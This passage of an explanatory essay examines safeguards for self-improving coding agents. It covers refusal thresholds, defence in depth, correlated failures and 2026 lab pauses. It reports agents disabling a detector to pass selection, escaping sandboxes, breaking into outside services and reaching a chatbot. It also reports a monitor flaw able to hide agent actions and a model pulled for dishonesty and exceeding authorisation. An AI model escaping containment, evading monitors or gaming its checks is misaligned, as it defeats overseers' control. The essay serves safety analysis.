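If selection can remove safe behaviour, it should also be able to preserve it. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people turned wolves into dogs, and that a breeding experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. They also warn that breeding bees to increase honey production resulted in "killer bees". Breeding for tameness worked because the breeders could observe the trait they wanted and selected for it directly.

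A self-improving loop would need tests that do the same for safe behaviour, and the way it combines them with the coding score matters. Suppose it adds the two together:

total = task score + λ × refusal rate

AFlow's evolved workflow gained 11.7 points in accuracy and lost 30.7 points in refusals, so it would outscore the original unless λ, the weight on refusals, were above about 0.38 (11.7/30.7). A minimum standard for refusals is safer, because no gain in coding can make up for failing it. For example, a variant might have to refuse at least as many harmful requests as the starting agent before it could become a parent.

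Each variant must be compared with the starting agent, not with its parent. If each child were allowed to be two percentage points worse than its parent, a lineage of 20 edits could lose 40 points without failing a check. Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from the first response for this reason. A minimum standard would also have a drawback, because some of the variants it rejected might have led to better agents.

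The tests also need to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, or an agent could pass by refusing everything. The tests have to be out of the agents' reach, because a loop that rewards passing a test can favour agents that disable it, as happened with the detector for made-up tool calls. Researchers also need a second set of tests that isn't used for selection, since the winning variant may be overfitted to the first set.

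Such tests are easiest to write for behaviour that people can specify exactly, as in the October 2026 study of archives. For a general coding agent, people could judge the variants, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model on those judgments to reduce the work. The loop would then select the variants that the model rates highly, including any it rates highly by mistake.

Testing for safety also means running the code. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open the question of how a search could find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. A loop that screens out dangerous variants still has to create and run them first, so it needs a sandbox as much as a loop without screening does.

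## Whether the safeguards hold together, from small experiments to AI laboratories

Every safeguard in the DGM's case has gaps, but a defender can still argue that the experiments are safe. To do damage outside, an agent would have to escape its container before the time limit, act without anyone noticing in time, and be capable of causing harm once out, so a gap in one safeguard doesn't refute the argument. Engineers call this layering of safeguards defence in depth, and AI companies rely on it too. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy".

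### What three imperfect layers are worth

Suppose that three safeguards each fail in one case out of ten. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same case is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. Three mediocre safeguards would add up to a good one.

Now suppose that 2% of cases involve something that defeats all three at once, while each safeguard still fails in one case out of ten overall. In the other 98% of cases, each safeguard must then fail with a lower probability q:

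0.02 + 0.98 × q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.082

The chance that all three fail becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × q³ ≈ 0.0205

or about one in 49. That is roughly 20 times worse, yet a team that tested each safeguard separately would measure a failure rate of 10% in both situations. The table shows how little a fourth safeguard of the same quality would help.

| Share of cases that defeat every layer | Three layers all fail | Four layers all fail |
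|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 507 | 1 in 912 |
| 1% | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 |
| 2% | 1 in 49 | 1 in 50 |

These rates are invented, but they show why effort should go into reducing the shared causes. Halving those from 2% to 1% nearly halves the risk, while adding another layer barely changes it.

The defender can also include a safeguard in the multiplication only if it could stop the harm in question. Only the container, the time limit and the model's lack of ability protect against a leak of private data. Little except the review before release protects against a hidden security flaw in a variant that a developer installs. The five premises therefore supply only three layers against the leak and little more than one against the flaw.

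### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers have relied on independence before, in N-version programming. Several people each write their own version of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts that wear out tend to fail at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software does not automatically get the same benefit, because its faults come from the design.

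Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption. They gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that read radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

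Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected. A program from California failed on all 323 tests that one program from Virginia failed, so it would have been worthless as a backup for the Virginia program.

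The programmers had made the same mistakes without copying from each other. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

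The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications, and that N-version programming may still be useful even if it is less reliable than the theory predicts. Some proponents of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain of inaccurate accounts of their work and stress that they examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

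The comparison with the DGM is loose because the 27 programs all did the same job, while a container and a person reading code do different ones. A misunderstanding that defeats one of these safeguards need not affect the other, so the DGM's layers are probably less alike than the students' programs. The experiment doesn't measure how alike the layers are, but it does show that having different people build the safeguards doesn't establish that they fail independently.

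It applies most closely to systems that use several AI models to check the same code. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper, and that people have begun experimenting with producing many. If one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect different mistakes than there was when 27 students wrote them.

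A team could avoid assuming that the safeguards fail independently by testing them together. To show with 95% confidence that they all fail together in fewer than one case in 1,000, it would need to run about 3,000 realistic attacks, all unsuccessful. At the price of a SWE-bench task in the DGM experiments, that would cost around $17,500, nearly as much as the main run. Life-critical systems require far lower failure rates, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. A small university run doesn't need that level of reliability, so the test is expensive but possible for the DGM.

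### Causes that reach several layers

A single misconfiguration can weaken two safeguards that looked separate. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents bypassed two restrictions by exploiting one software service. Similarly, if researchers running a small experiment keep the logs in a folder that the agent can write to, that one mistake weakens both the isolation and the record.

Shared software has a similar effect, because one attack can defeat two barriers that rely on the same flawed component. OpenAI later found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by several popular web programs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), an attacker could run code on an affected system by sending it malicious data. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but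 had not released a new version.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network controls so that one compromised program or service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. These changes reduce the shared causes of failure instead of adding another layer of safeguards.

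Using one model as both agent and reviewer is another shared cause of failure, since the reviewer may miss what the agent missed. OpenAI is moving toward more of this dependence because it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. It argues that its safeguards will then grow stronger as the models improve. That is an advantage over human review, which doesn't speed up when the agents do. But if the same family of models attacks, monitors and repairs the defences, a weakness in that family can affect all three tasks.

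Safeguards are less likely to fail together when they rely on different kinds of evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity. Other models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript. A model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning might fool a reader of the transcript but still trigger a probe. Outsiders can't tell from this description how often both checks would fail together.

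A rise in capability puts pressure on every layer. A stronger model is better at finding openings, at writing edits that look routine and at causing damage afterwards. Suppose that a new model triples each safeguard's failure rate, from 10% to 30%. Even if the failures remain independent, the chance that all three fail rises to

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or one in 37, which is 27 times the earlier figure. A team that swaps the model in an old experiment therefore can't assume that the other layers will make up for the one it has weakened.

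The best evidence on whether the safeguards fail together comes from September, when OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of its agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers, according to the statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while also hiding from the monitors. So isolation failed, and monitoring would probably have caught the easy escapes, but agents might still have been able to hide harder ones.

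Monitoring also had flaws. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed parts of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, reported on 22 October that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. An agent that combined such a flaw with a way out of its sandbox would have got past both safeguards.

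### The same case in two settings

The DGM's argument concerns a small experiment, and its premises change at a company that uses AI to help build its next model. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that about 30,000 agents have been at work at once. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%.

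People also still direct the research. Agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI says "fully autonomous" self-improvement "is not happening today", in a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

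Sarma and colleagues, writing for the American research institute RAND in October 2026, warn that nobody systematically collects reports on how much AI research the laboratories have automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements started with an AI's idea. Their finding that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda therefore covers only what companies have made public.

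| Premise | University run such as the DGM | Laboratory where AI helps build its successor |
|---|---|---|
| The agents run in isolation | Mostly plausible. The run needs a container, a store for results and a connection to a model, so a careful team can check every opening. | Harder to achieve. Research agents work with the laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. |
| Limits bound the run | Strong. The main run had 80 rounds, a cost of about $22,000 and frozen weights. | Weak. The purpose is to train a better model, and many agents work in parallel. |
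| The record lets people trace and undo changes | Good for code. Researchers can read every edit and restore old versions. | Partial. Staff can restore old weights but cannot read what a model has learned. |
| People inspect the changes | Feasible. One person could have read all 80 code changes. | Only for a selection. Automated monitors read most activity and pass alerts to staff. |
| The models could do little harm | Plausible for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Zhang and colleagues offered no measurements. | No longer a safe assumption. In August, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability. |

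An AI laboratory has better security staff than a university, and more data and computing power for monitoring. These advantages matter, but they don't make the missing premises true. The limits on a DGM run are strong because nobody needs the run to produce a new foundation model. A laboratory cannot accept the same limits without giving up its purpose.

Access makes the difference larger. Sarma and colleagues compare an AI research agent's access to an insider's, and warn that someone who took control of such an agent could subtly influence the development of later systems. While a faulty DGM variant can pass its fault to its descendants in one archive, a faulty research agent could affect a model that millions of people use, through a training change that looks as ordinary as an edit to a log format.

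The laboratories do not rely on the DGM's argument. OpenAI's August post lists three safeguards: monitoring, security measures and alignment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, and more on alignment as models gain wider access. Alignment is a safeguard that the DGM's case leaves out, but it can also fail. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised, according to an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

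### How the laboratories responded to failure

On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised the research systems, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. It also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Some work resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, a pause it announced on 18 August. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, so its agents may run a great deal of code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs were still on hold when the pause was announced, while smaller training runs and work on products continued. OpenAI later said it had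 restarted the largest run on 28 August.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had also halted its external security evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again after an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, this time halting reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. During the pause, it let its agents attack the research environment, repaired the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed both activities 11 days later, on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models test the barriers continuously.

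These measures require money and time. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Under the rules it described then, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Stopping after a failure and arguing beforehand

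A defender can reasonably say that this is how safeguards are supposed to work. Engineers in every field find faults in use, stop to repair them and carry on, and a company that paused its own training has done more than state good intentions. In a separate post, OpenAI says the first pause put into action its commitment to slow or stop unsafe development. Its detection has also improved. According to Business Today, when OpenAI replayed the July attack through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

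The replay is encouraging but easy to overrate, since OpenAI had studied that attack when it expanded the system. The September incident is better evidence because the company did not know about the gap in advance. Monitoring worked when isolation failed, which is the purpose of defence in depth. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it came, but staff still had to stop the run by hand.

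Stopping an agent and repairing the safeguards works only if the first failure is tolerable. In July, the agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services before OpenAI stopped them. In September, the first known result was a question to a chatbot. Nobody chose the order of these events, and a company can't count on discovering the next unknown flaw through something harmless. The repairs after July also left a gap that the September agent used, and the tests that followed found more. Each repair closes a known gap, but people keep finding new ones, which suggests that others remain.

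A small experiment is better suited to learning from failure. If a DGM run goes wrong inside its container, the researchers lose at most a few weeks and about $22,000, and no customer is waiting for the result. They can stop the run, change the setup and start again. But they must first notice the failure, and the DGM had no alarm like OpenAI's, only a time limit and people who read the results.

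On 28 September, while its training was paused, OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure for itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls a "north star". It doesn't expect to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complications. Under this proposal, people who want to continue training would have to make the case for it first, whereas a pause begins only after something has prompted it.

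The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommended measures:

- Developers attack their own sandboxes, and every service a model could reach, with versions of the model taken from the training run.
- They store transcripts where nobody can alter them afterwards.
- They track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further training.
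- An alarm alerts a person on duty and can pause the run automatically.

Several of these measures would suit a university experiment, and storing the logs outside the agent's reach takes almost no resources. An AI laboratory can test its sandbox by having the model in training try to escape, but training continues after the test, and the later model may be stronger than the version tested.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not settle whether a model is safe to use inside the company or to release. A written safety case also offers little protection if nobody has checked its assumptions, as OpenAI's own showed in September. Thezvi doubts the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried out all of it.

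By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The company's safety group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Outsiders have had a smaller role. METR and Redwood found flaws that OpenAI's staff had missed, but such findings do not give them the power to stop a run from starting.

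Competition also affects how long a company is willing to wait. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the site ai-today.org, described an OpenAI proposal to require every laboratory to show that its safeguards are adequate before building AI beyond agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and that shared rules would reduce this pressure. The proposal, as summarised, does not set the first level or explain how a laboratory would pass the check, so a laboratory can agree to the rule without knowing when it would have to stop.
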